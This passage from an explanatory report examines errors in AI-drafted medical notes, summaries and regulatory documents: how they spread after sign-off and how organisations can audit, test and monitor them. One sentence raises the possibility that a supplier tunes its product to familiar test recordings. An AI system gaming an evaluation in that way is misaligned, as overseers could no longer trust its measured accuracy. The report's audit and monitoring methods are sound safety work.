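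Checking the drafts thoroughly would also take a long time. The source documents for one application ran to 18,870 pages. At one minute per page, reading them all would take about 315 hours, more than three times the estimated 100 hours for writing the summaries by hand. A human writer presumably doesn't read every page in that time either, but does choose which pages to read. Someone checking an AI draft may look only at the pages it cites and miss an important result elsewhere.

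The drafts were also three to five times as long as those by expert writers. Long descriptions of methods can make a summary look thorough even when it omits important results. The team did not compare finished documents, so the time savings apply only to first drafts. Employees of Takeda and Weave did the work, and both companies paid for it.

The Pfizer contest supplied no data about individual patients, so it did not test safety narratives, which describe what happened to a person who had a serious medical problem during a trial. The order of events matters in these narratives. If a patient developed a rash before taking the drug, a draft that reverses the order could make the drug look responsible. A reviewer would need the patient's dated records to confirm which came first.

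### The companies' own figures

McKinsey, which built a drafting tool with the drug company Merck, says the tool cut the time to complete a study report from 2–3 weeks to 3–4 days. According to other McKinsey figures cited by EMARKETER, the average time to produce a human-reviewed draft fell from 180 to 80 hours, and errors fell by half.

Unlike the Takeda figures, the 80 hours include human review, which makes them more useful. The halving of errors is harder to interpret because it covers data, messages, citations, terminology and typography together. In a hypothetical report with 100 spelling mistakes and 10 wrong numbers, a tool that removed 60 spelling mistakes but added five wrong numbers would halve the total and make the report more misleading. Merck's data errors may have fallen too, but we can't tell from the total alone.

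Other companies report smaller or less direct savings. A manager at the software company Yseop says in *Drug Discovery and Development* that drafting time for study reports typically falls by about 30%. *AI-Assisted RWE Study Design and Reporting*, a 2026 conference abstract about a commercial product, asked users to estimate how long equivalent documents would take by hand. Some of these users worked for regulators, but they were assessing the product, not being tested on how many errors they caught.

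These companies benefit if customers believe their tools work, so their figures should be treated with caution, though they may still be accurate. A drug company considering such a tool could ask for the number of serious errors before and after review, and for the documents reviewers used to find those errors.

### How common are these failures?

A single well-documented case can show that an error is possible and how it happened. It can't show how often such errors happen, because that also requires knowing how many times people used AI without a problem. Drug companies that review their AI drafts well would not normally appear in warning letters about inadequate review.

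Enforcement cases can also miss failures involving AI. Purolea told investigators that it had used AI. If another company said nothing, the FDA might cite it for similar unreviewed procedures without knowing that AI wrote them. More letters about AI could mean that misuse is spreading, or that investigators have started to ask about AI.

The reports about Elsa are just as hard to turn into an error rate. If each of its 6,000 weekly users asked 10 questions a week, Elsa would produce 60,000 answers a week. Three employees' accounts of invented studies could be true whether Elsa invented a study in ten of those answers or in several thousand. The accounts also include only the invented studies that someone noticed.

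## What happens to an error after sign-off

Other clinicians later copy from signed notes, coders bill from them, and language models may summarise them, so an error missed at sign-off can end up in documents written by people who have never met the patient.

### One false diagnosis in five places

Suppose a woman sees her GP about a painful knee and mentions that her brother has type 2 diabetes. The scribe lists type 2 diabetes in her own medical history, and the GP signs the note without noticing.

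While the text was a draft, the GP knew that software had written it and that it might be wrong. The signed entry has a doctor's name and a date, and looks the same as a diagnosis a doctor typed in after a blood test. Most diagnoses in signed notes are probably correct, so the next reader has little reason to question this one. The GP might still spot the error at the patient's next visit, or the patient might see the entry on the patient portal and recognise the illness as her brother's.

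Three months later, another GP starts a new note by copying her medical history from the old one. The GP could notice that she takes no diabetes drugs and that her last blood sugar result was normal. But some people control diabetes through diet alone, so neither fact proves the diagnosis wrong.

The second GP refers her to a knee surgeon, who knows her only from a letter that lists diabetes among her conditions. The best remaining check is a conversation with her, such as a nurse asking before the operation which diabetes drugs she takes.

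Meanwhile, a coder checks that the first note supports a billing code for type 2 diabetes, and assigns it. The code may also add the patient to the practice's list for diabetic eye screening. An invitation to screening would give her another chance to object.

Before the operation, a language model summarises her record. It finds diabetes in two notes, a letter and a billing code. All four go back to one remark about her brother, though they look like separate pieces of evidence. Any source links in the summary lead to signed notes that say she has diabetes, so comparing the summary with its source seems to confirm the mistake. To find it, someone would need other evidence, such as the recording, a blood test or the patient's own account.

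If five people each had an independent 20% chance of questioning the diagnosis, there would be a 33% chance that none of them did (0.8⁵). In practice, later readers may be less likely to question it, because each copy makes it look better established. Even if someone corrects the first note, the copies may stay wrong.

### A real case in London

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports a similar case. A healthy man in his mid-20s received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening. His GP record contained a summary by an AI tool called Annie, dated around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary listed chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses, but not tonsillitis. It also gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

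A member of staff had noticed the mistake. According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, this person started to correct the summary, got distracted and accidentally saved the original version. That entry presumably led to the screening invitation. A nurse who saw the man for a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them found the false summary in his record.

Noble called this a one-off human error. Another NHS employee thought such errors were "fairly inevitable" when AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both could be right. This draft reached the record even though the fake address made it unusually easy to recognise as wrong.

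### Do later AI summaries repeat the error?

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when one language model reads what another has written. They had models read the notes from 300 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, and write the hospital course section of each discharge summary.

In one experiment, researchers chose a diagnosis that did not appear in the patient's record. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reworded a passage in one of the notes and then added the diagnosis as a possibility doctors had not ruled out. A control record had the same reworded passage without the diagnosis. The researchers counted the diagnosis as repeated if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the control.

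Some of the added diagnoses often occur with the patient's main illness ("related" in the table), while others rarely do. Another model rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how accurately each model summarized the unaltered records.

| Model that wrote the summary | Related diagnoses repeated | Unrelated diagnoses repeated | Accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
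| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The two models rated most accurate repeated the added diagnoses most often, and the model rated least accurate repeated them least often. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but one would be plausible. The models' instructions were to write only from the notes and to keep any uncertainty in them, so a model that follows these instructions well will also repeat a mistake in the notes.

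The models also almost always kept the uncertainty, stating the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. But these results are for "possible diabetes". The woman's record contains a definite diagnosis of diabetes, which a model might repeat more often.

Standard quality scores missed the problem. These were ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which measure how closely a summary resembles the clinician's version in wording and meaning, and a model's ratings of accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Only two of 70 comparisons between altered and control records showed a statistically detectable change, fewer than the three or four expected by chance, and both changes were small. The scores describe the whole summary, so one added phrase barely affects them, even if that phrase leads to an unnecessary scan.

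A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be truly unsupported; most of the others were reasonable given the record. The summaries repeated seven of the 14, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers deliberately chose repeated diagnoses for half of the sample, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often models repeat errors.

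### Longer records

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues lengthened the records without adding false diagnoses. They inserted AI summaries of the earlier notes until the summaries made up as much as half of the record. For comparison, they lengthened other copies of the same records by equal amounts with either standard filler or text copied from earlier notes.

When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, all seven models tested wrote hospital courses that resembled the clinician's version slightly less than they did with copied text. Their ROUGE-L scores were 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points lower. For the main model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the share of statements supported by the clinician's version fell by 3.7 points. These effects are modest. Even when half of the record was AI text, the accuracy rating dropped by only about half as much as it usually varies between runs.

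Having a model reword the copied notes without changing their content made almost no difference, so the effect came from what the AI summaries contained, not their style. The later summaries were longer and included more statements that the clinician had not made, but the share that contradicted the clinician's version barely changed. Some of the apparent loss of quality may therefore come from detail that is true but unnecessary.

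Both experiments used synthetic AI text in records that predate language models, so the mix of human and AI writing in a current hospital could produce different results. About 95% of the diagnoses that Qwen added used the exact title from the official coding system, which is not how doctors usually write. The researchers tested only one round of summarising, so they could not see whether errors build up as models summarise earlier summaries. All the models had openly available weights, and the most capable commercial models might behave differently.

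### Can a model recognise a false statement?

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar and colleagues tested whether models notice false medical information. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the method. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus, into each of a set of real discharge notes. The researchers also used a set of simulated cases and 140 social media posts containing health myths. They asked 20 models to identify any incorrect or made-up medical information.

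The models accepted the false recommendation in nearly half of the tests with discharge notes; the headline of HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) gives the figure as 47%. Across all three types of material, they accepted about a third of the false claims. A commentary carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai's press release *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

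"Accepted" means the model failed to flag the claim even though the prompt asked it to look for false information. More false statements might get through at a hospital that asks only for a summary.

The higher rate for discharge notes does not prove that models trust a medical document more than a social media post, because the false claims were different, and a well-known health myth may be easier to recognise than invented advice about milk. The study gives better evidence that presentation matters in its tests of the same material with different arguments attached. Appeals to authority made the models more likely to accept false claims, while appeals to popularity cut acceptance to about one in eight. Signed notes often state diagnoses in an assertive tone, which *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found did more than any other factor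 to make models accept misinformation.

Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Newer models may do better still, at least with bad medical advice. But "type 2 diabetes" is an ordinary diagnosis, so a model could question it only by comparing it with something else in the record, such as the woman's blood results.

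### Copied errors are not new

Errors spread through medical records long before language models. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter published in August, that clinicians already spread mistakes by copying and reusing text, and they cite a 2017 review of copying in electronic records. Campbell (2025), in *Quarter of patients 'have found errors in their medical records'*, reports on a survey of 1,800 adults in England in which almost one in four had found a mistake in their records. Some records listed illnesses the patient had never had, and some patients had missed tests or received medication they did not need. The survey asked about errors in general, not specifically about AI.

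The woman's diabetes could therefore have entered her record through a typing mistake and spread in much the same way. But a language model can make the copies harder to find. When a GP copies a paragraph, the wording stays the same, so a hospital can find the other copies by searching for identical text. A language model may turn "type 2 diabetes" into "diabetic, diet-controlled", which that search would miss. Rewording can also change the meaning, for example by dropping the "possible" from a possible diagnosis, though that rarely happened in the experiment.

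A flaw in an AI scribe can also cause the same mistake for many patients. A scribe that confuses two drug names can do so in every clinic that uses it, whereas a doctor who confuses them usually affects only their own patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes a speaker who warned that such patterns are easy to miss when nobody can tell which errors came from AI.

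The experiment with longer records directly compared an old problem, copied text, with a new one, AI summaries of the same length. Copied text made little difference to the later summaries, while AI summaries made them slightly worse. Liu and others found in 2022 that repetitive notes impaired the language-processing models of that time, so newer models may be less affected by copying.

### The case for measuring after signing

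Sorin and Klang were replying to a February 2026 editorial, *AI Scribes*. In it, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) accept that scribes save time and often produce reasonable notes, but argue that nobody yet knows whether scribes are safe. They want researchers to compare patient outcomes when clinicians use scribes with outcomes when they take notes in other ways. The comparison matters because tired clinicians also make mistakes, and scribes might prevent some of them.

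The editorial also describes scribes as a "gateway technology", because what a scribe records determines what later clinicians and other AI tools can act on. Sorin and Klang, who both worked on the 20-model study, want researchers to follow errors from the visit into the signed note, and then into later notes, referrals, orders, registries and AI summaries. At each stage, researchers would check whether the information was still complete and correct, whether anyone had fixed the error and whether it had affected care.

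Their best argument is about omissions. If a note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that the patient ever mentioned it. If it leaves out the reason for a treatment, a later clinician may continue the treatment without knowing why. An audit of the draft would count each omission as one error, whether it had no effect or delayed a diagnosis by a year.

Neither article presents new data, and the study they call for would be difficult. Researchers who find a false allergy in a patient's current record have to get it corrected, so they can't wait to see where it spreads. They could look back through old records, but they would need to know what people said at the original visit. Many errors also take years to matter, or never do. If a hospital waited for evidence of harm before fixing a faulty scribe, it would be too late for some patients, so hospitals still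 need to check drafts and signed notes.

### Documented harm

The London case is one of the clearest published examples of an AI-written error that affected a person and not just the record. The man briefly worried that he had diabetes and received an invitation to a screening he did not need, but no injury was reported.

Most other accounts are complaints or examples of errors, with little information about what happened next. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on 44 stories from people in England who chose to respond. One came from a healthcare professional who found a misdiagnosis in an AI summary of their own care. The error was eventually corrected, but they called the experience "very traumatising". Their distress is a form of harm, but nothing in the account suggests that they received the wrong treatment. Healthwatch says it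 is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do.

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes further examples from Healthwatch, which the Guardian reported in August 2026. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped "null" and the patient was told they had the damage. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that a patient found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter.

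Some errors could clearly have caused serious harm. Yazdany, a rheumatologist at San Francisco General Hospital, described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision was to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". It is unclear from the example whether the patient took any more of it.

AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes a survey by ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit. Of 124 safety, quality, risk and compliance leaders, 9% (about 11 people) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The question covered all AI tools, and an error that reaches a patient does not necessarily injure them. In August 2026, ECRI expanded its incident-reporting network to collect reports of AI errors and near misses.

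The lack of documented injuries from scribe errors is weak evidence that scribes are safe, because few organisations can find such injuries. If a patient has an allergic reaction, the hospital may record a medication error without learning that a scribe left the allergy out. British rules may not do much to help find these injuries either. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) quotes August guidance from the UK medicines and devices regulator, which says that scribes are not regulated as medical devices if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. NHS England had advised in 2025 that summarising tools probably were.

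England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has begun to investigate how AI scribes have contributed, or could contribute, to patient harm in hospitals. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, from HSSIB, notes that systems for recognising and reporting AI incidents are not yet mature enough to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks. HSSIB expects to publish its investigation report in summer 2027.

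## How to measure the errors that get past review

Few organisations can trace an injury back to an AI draft, so most need another way to learn how many errors remain after sign-off. Software can easily count reviewers' edits and clicks, but those counts don't show how many errors the reviewers missed. To measure that, someone has to compare signed documents with their sources, or give reviewers drafts that contain known errors.

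| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | Problems that someone noticed and took the trouble to report | Silence may mean good drafts, busy staff or unnoticed errors |
| Edit rate | How much text reviewers change | Style changes raise it, while correcting a dangerous dose barely affects it |
| Share of drafts signed unedited | How often reviewers change nothing | Careful reading of a good draft looks the same as no reading |
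| Time the draft was open | Whether the reviewer had time to read it | An open window doesn't show that anyone was reading |
| Source links opened | Which statements someone may have checked | No link leads to an omitted fact, and reviewers may check the record another way |
| Independent comparison of signed documents with their sources | Errors that remain after sign-off | It is slow, and auditors miss errors too |
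| Seeded-error test | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Planted errors and test conditions may differ from real ones |

### Reports, edits and clicks

Users rarely give feedback on AI responses. In the pilot described in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, they rated 47 of 815 responses, 25 positively and 22 negatively. The 22 negative ratings can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows what users thought of the other 768 responses.

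Staff also report some problems more readily than others. According to *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey about electronic records in general, Swiss physicians reported 70.5% of incidents involving system reliability through formal channels, but only 36.9% of patient identification errors. Everyone notices a crash, but a doctor can correct a wrong line in a note without reporting it. Reports can alert a hospital to a new kind of error, but more reports may only mean that staff have become more willing to report.

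The UC Davis pilot showed how poorly edit rates reflect safety, and a much larger set of notes now provides further evidence. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 US visits from 2023 to 2026 in which clinicians used an AI scribe. They estimate that in more than 45% of the edited notes, the clinician had added something the scribe's inputs did not support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that arrived after the visit. That improves the record but doesn't correct a mistake in the draft, so even a scribe that made no errors could have a high edit rate. The estimate is rough because language models identified the edits. All the researchers also have ties to Abridge, which sells a scribe.

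The time a draft was open is most useful when it is very short. At about 240 words a minute, a 600-word note takes two and a half minutes to read, so a doctor who signs it after five seconds can't have read it all. If the draft was open for 20 minutes, the doctor may have studied it or been on the phone.

Clicks on source links are more specific. Scout, a tool at Duke Health that answers questions about a patient's record, links every claim to the note or result behind it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks in 11 months, and that users agree to logging for safety monitoring. A hospital with a similar tool could find out whether reviewers ever open the links beside drug doses, although a reviewer can open a link and still misread what it shows.

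Duke's researchers also checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand during a trial in late 2025 and found nothing fabricated. If the claims were independent, this result is consistent with a fabrication rate of up to about 1.6% (3 ÷ 187). The check did not test the people who relied on Scout.

### How to audit signed documents

Auditors need the organisation to have kept the source, the unedited draft, the signed document and, if possible, the model version. With all of these, they can tell whether the reviewer corrected an error, missed it or introduced it. The model version may be hard to obtain. None of the three products that Fox and colleagues audited supplied a version number, so the researchers could only record the dates of the notes.

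A computer should then pick documents at random from everything staff signed, including documents signed on night shifts and drafts signed without edits. If clinicians choose the documents, they may leave out the ones they barely read.

Serious errors are rare in most samples, so it makes sense to check more of the documents where an error could do most harm. The results then need weighting. Suppose clinicians sign 10,000 notes a month, and 1,000 of these change a patient's medicines. Auditors check 300 of the 1,000 and 300 of the other 9,000. They find serious errors in 18 of the first group (6%) and three of the second (1%). Adding the groups together gives 21 in 600, or 3.5%, which is too high because medicine changes make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the notes. The correct estimate is:

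(0.1 × 6%) + (0.9 × 1%) = 1.5%

Auditors shouldn't know who signed a document, since they may go easy on a respected colleague. They should start from the source, list the important facts and look for each one in the document. If a second clinician checks the suspected errors, the organisation can mix in passages known to be correct. In the three-scribe audit, clinicians accepted nearly every suspected error they saw, and known-correct passages would have shown whether they were simply agreeing.

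Grading errors by severity requires written definitions. Fox and colleagues used three levels: critical errors could plausibly change treatment or safety, supporting errors make the record worse without changing what happens next, and peripheral errors have no likely consequence. In the companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two AI models that graded facts without written definitions barely agreed (kappa 0.18). With definitions, kappa was 0.66, but that test used a different pair of models and more facts, so the definitions may not explain the whole improvement.

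At least two people should check some of the same documents separately. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts looked for unsupported statements in 100 summaries that doctors had written. They agreed on only about half of them, even though each expert spent 30 hours on the task.

The overlap between two auditors also gives a rough idea of what both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. A formula that biologists use to count wild animals estimates the total:

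20 × 18 ÷ 15 = 24

The two lists contain 23 different errors, so the auditors probably missed about one. The true number of missed errors is likely higher, because auditors, like reviewers, tend to miss the same hard errors.

Finally, the audit should include documents that people wrote without AI. The same two experts found 286 unsupported statements in the doctors' 100 summaries and 114 in 100 AI summaries. Some of the doctors' statements may have been true, since the experts compared each summary with only one part of the patient's record, and a doctor may know things that this part doesn't mention.

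Clinicians' notes are useful for comparison but not reliable enough to be the standard for accuracy. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, all 98 clinician-written notes differed from their transcripts in at least one way that mattered. Auditors should therefore check both the AI notes and the clinicians' notes against the recording. They should also report accuracy separately from overall quality. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored higher overall than clinicians' notes for the same 18 appointments (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40) but slightly lower for accuracy.

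### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Random audits are a slow way to measure how well reviewers catch errors. If auditors check 400 drafts and find serious errors in 20 (5%), they have only 20 cases for judging the reviewers. A seeded-error test can supply more cases.

Suppose testers plant 40 serious errors and reviewers catch 24, a detection rate of 60%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the 95% confidence interval:

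[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.6, *n* is 40 and *z* is 1.96, so the interval runs from about 45% to 74%. With serious errors in 5% of drafts, the escaped-error formula gives:

5% × (1 − 0.60) = 2.0% of signed documents

If the true detection rate is 74%, about 1.3% of signed documents still contain a serious error, compared with about 2.8% if the rate is 45%. At 10,000 notes a month, that is about 130 or 280 notes with serious errors.

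The 5% is uncertain too, because an audit that finds 20 faulty drafts in 400 is consistent with a true rate of about 3.3% to 7.6%. Allowing for both uncertainties widens the range for signed documents to roughly 1.1% to 3.5%.

The interval would be even wider if only a few people took the test. Suppose four reviewers each saw 10 of the errors, and results from the same person were slightly correlated (*ρ* = 0.1 in the earlier formula for grouped runs). The 40 errors would then count as about 21 independent errors, and the interval for detection would run from 39% to 78%. Testing 20 reviewers with two errors each is better. Each reviewer would need to read 40 drafts to keep errors as rare as they are in real work, which would take 80 minutes at two minutes per draft.

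Real reviewers may do worse than 60%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a planted-error study that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, separate from their test of two scribes. In it, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They missed omissions about as often as factual errors, which is surprising because omissions should be much harder to notice.

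Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. Reviewers may look harder because they know about the test, and testers may choose errors that stand out. Clumsy editing also leaves clues. Clinical notes often state the same fact more than once, so a tester who changes a dose in the medication list may leave the correct dose in the plan. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note passed the study's checks.

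Other features of a test make errors harder to find. The reviewer usually hasn't met the patient, so if a note records a chest examination that never happened, the reviewer can't catch the error from memory. Testers may also invent subtler errors than the tool normally makes. Copying real errors from the organisation's own audits helps testers choose realistic errors and mix them in realistic proportions, but it leaves out any kind of error that the auditors can't detect.

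Planted errors must stay out of live records, because a reviewer can notice an error and still save it by accident, as a staff member did with a false summary in the London case. The safest place for a test is a separate copy of the record system, with invented patients and no connection to prescribing, billing or the patient portal. Testers should list every planted error and delete the drafts afterwards. A drug company can run the test in a copy of its document system, with procedure numbers that the factory doesn't use, so that no operator trains on a false soaking time.

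### Monitoring over time

The share of signed documents with an error can stay the same while review gets much worse. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of them, 2% of signed documents still contain one. If a better model halves the draft error rate to 2.5% but reviewers catch only 20%, the result is still 2%. An organisation therefore needs to measure both the error rate in drafts and the share of errors that reviewers catch.

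Coiera and Fraile-Navarro suggest re-evaluating AI scribes periodically as suppliers update the underlying models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in escaped errors from 2% to 4% after an update, auditors would need to check about 1,140 signed documents from before the update and as many from after it. They would need fewer if they ran the same stored recordings through both versions, because the difficulty of the visits would stay the same.

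Suppliers don't always announce updates, so a hospital could also run the same small set of recordings through the tool every month and check whether the notes change. It would first need to run the set several times on one version to learn how much the notes normally vary. It should also add new recordings over time, since a supplier could tune its product to familiar ones. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) offers a similar approach for tools that search patient records, with tests designed for continuous monitoring.

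Repeating the seeded-error test shows whether reviewers have become less careful as they get used to the tool, but small tests can mislead. If reviewers catch 24 of 40 errors in the first test and 16 of 40 a year later, the true change could be anything from a slight rise to a fall of 41 percentage points. Each test would need about 95 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%. Between tests, edit rates and reading times can serve as warnings. If they fall but audits show that the drafts are no better, reviewers are probably checking less.

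### When an AI judge can replace a human auditor

An AI judge is a language model that compares a document with its source and marks possible errors. It can check every document, which is impractical for human auditors. It is also fairly good at judging the statements a document contains. Fox and colleagues cite a test by Chung and colleagues in which the best AI checker, with access to the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written hospital summaries.

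AI judges perform close to chance at detecting omissions when they are only asked whether anything is missing. The best method in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* was to have the judge list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. This method flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of notes without one.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission. The judge would flag about 55 of those and 53 of the others, so only half of its flags would be right. It could still help to estimate how common omissions are. It flags 10.8% of the notes in total, and a correction recovers the true rate:

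(flagged − false alarms) ÷ (detection − false alarms) = (10.8 − 6.2) ÷ (36.9 − 6.2) ≈ 15%

The correction works only if the judge performs as well on the hospital's notes as it did in the test. In the study, the settings that worked on the test notes did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes. A hospital would therefore need people to check a sample of its own notes, including ones the judge did not flag.

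A judge's scores can also be misleading. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, had a Mistral model score 103 summaries from their company's cancer care app. Some received low marks for completeness, which suggested that clinical information was missing. When people read those summaries, they found that the judge had marked them down mainly because the patient's name did not appear after the first sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that models may also favour their own writing. The judge should therefore come from a different developer than the scribe. Its version and instructions should stay fixed, or the effect of an update to the judge could be mistaken for a change in the notes.

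With those precautions, AI judges are useful for screening. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated check of AI replies to 1,570 patient messages. The check found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded, which suggests that clinicians avoid many of the worse drafts. However, the drafts they used failed to send a patient for more urgent care 1.1 percentage points more often than the discarded ones. Missing this kind of error is worrying, but among 132 drafts the difference amounts to only one or two messages.

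People should still audit omissions and decide how serious errors are, at least until a judge has matched them on the organisation's own documents.

### What existing programmes measure

Published evaluations have mostly measured time and satisfaction. Ekstrom reviewed six studies of AI scribes in everyday use, published between 2024 and 2026. None compared AI notes with human notes in a structured way, tested for automation bias or broke results down by the patient's language. The organisations may have measured these things without publishing the results.

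Ekstrom proposes checking each stage of the AI scribe separately, starting with how accurately it transcribes different accents and languages, then whether it identifies the right speaker, then what the note leaves out. Hospitals would deliberately include more visits that involve interpreters or several languages. Ekstrom also proposes comparing AI notes with the same clinician's earlier notes, colleagues' notes and transcripts. This would help locate the cause of an error, but it requires more recordings and staff time than a small clinic is likely to have.

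Stanford has collected safety ratings during ordinary work. Its tool, MedAgentBrief, drafted hospital summaries for 384 discharges, and physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 of them, according to Epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Stanford University (2026) reports omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. One physician rated a summary as likely to cause moderate harm because it omitted that the patient had already finished a course of antibiotics, but independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk. A programme that relies on one person's severity ratings would miss such disagreements.

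A hospital in Brescia, Italy, began collecting data in May 2026 on AI-written discharge documents for patients. Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues (2026) plan to enrol 200 people in the study, described in *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*. The treating physician compares each draft with the official discharge report and a recorded conversation, and withholds unsuitable drafts. A structured form then records errors in seven categories and their severity. The study will show how often physicians reject drafts and why, but finding the errors they miss would require someone else to check the documents that patients receive.

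## Ways to help reviewers catch more, and how well they work

An organisation that knows which errors get past its reviewers can choose a remedy to suit those errors. A reviewer who skims needs different help from one who reads every line but can't see that an allergy is missing. Researchers have tested several methods, though mostly on tasks other than checking a draft. Others have so far only been recommended.

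| Method | What it mainly addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Warning cues | Inattention and misplaced trust | Tested in a randomised trial, on diagnosis |
| Source links | False statements | Tested on medical questions and for ease of use |
| Disagreement between speech-recognition models | Misheard words | Tested on recordings, without reviewers |
| Fixed rules and a model checker | False statements and some omissions | Tested on AI agents, without reviewers |
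| Training | Inattention and unfamiliar kinds of error | In use, but the trials described here gave it to everyone |
| Protected review time | Any error that takes time to find, including omissions | Recommended |
| Second review of high-risk fields | Serious errors the first reviewer missed | Proposed, with indirect evidence |
| Blocking unreviewed text | Drafts that nobody has opened | Recommended |
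| Writing without AI | Tasks where checking takes longer than writing | Some evidence from everyday use |

### Warning cues

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial from the first half of 2026, led by the same researcher as the 2025 trial of flawed advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Both groups could open the flawed recommendations, but only one also saw warning cues.

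The cues appeared when a physician opened a recommendation. The top of the screen showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. A rating for the specific case appeared below, as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average confidence of three language models from different families. According to the trial's registry entry, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the light was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but under 100%, and green at 100%.

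Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, which gives a red light. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 85% average 95%, which gives an orange light.

Across all six cases, the group with the cues scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference when the advice was correct, they added about 15 points on the flawed cases. In the earlier 2025 trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points across six cases, so cues might recover about half of the loss. This comparison is rough because the 2025 trial used ChatGPT-4o and its control group received error-free advice.

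The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. This matters because an accuracy reminder costs almost nothing, while the traffic light needs three more models to assess every case. The result may also not carry over to drafts. When a red light appears beside a diagnosis, the doctor knows what to doubt, but on a 600-word note it doesn't show which line is wrong.

### When the light is wrongly green

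A green traffic light can also reassure a doctor about text that is wrong. The researchers anticipated this and noted in the registry entry that the usual cautions still applied to green lights.

False green lights may be more common in everyday use than in the trial. The researchers wrote the errors deliberately, and other models may detect such errors more easily than the mistakes that models make. With a visit note, all three models might use the same transcript. If the speech recognition had misheard a drug name, they could all find no conflict with the draft and give it a green light.

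Whether the light helps overall depends on how many errors it flags and how much less carefully people read when it is green:

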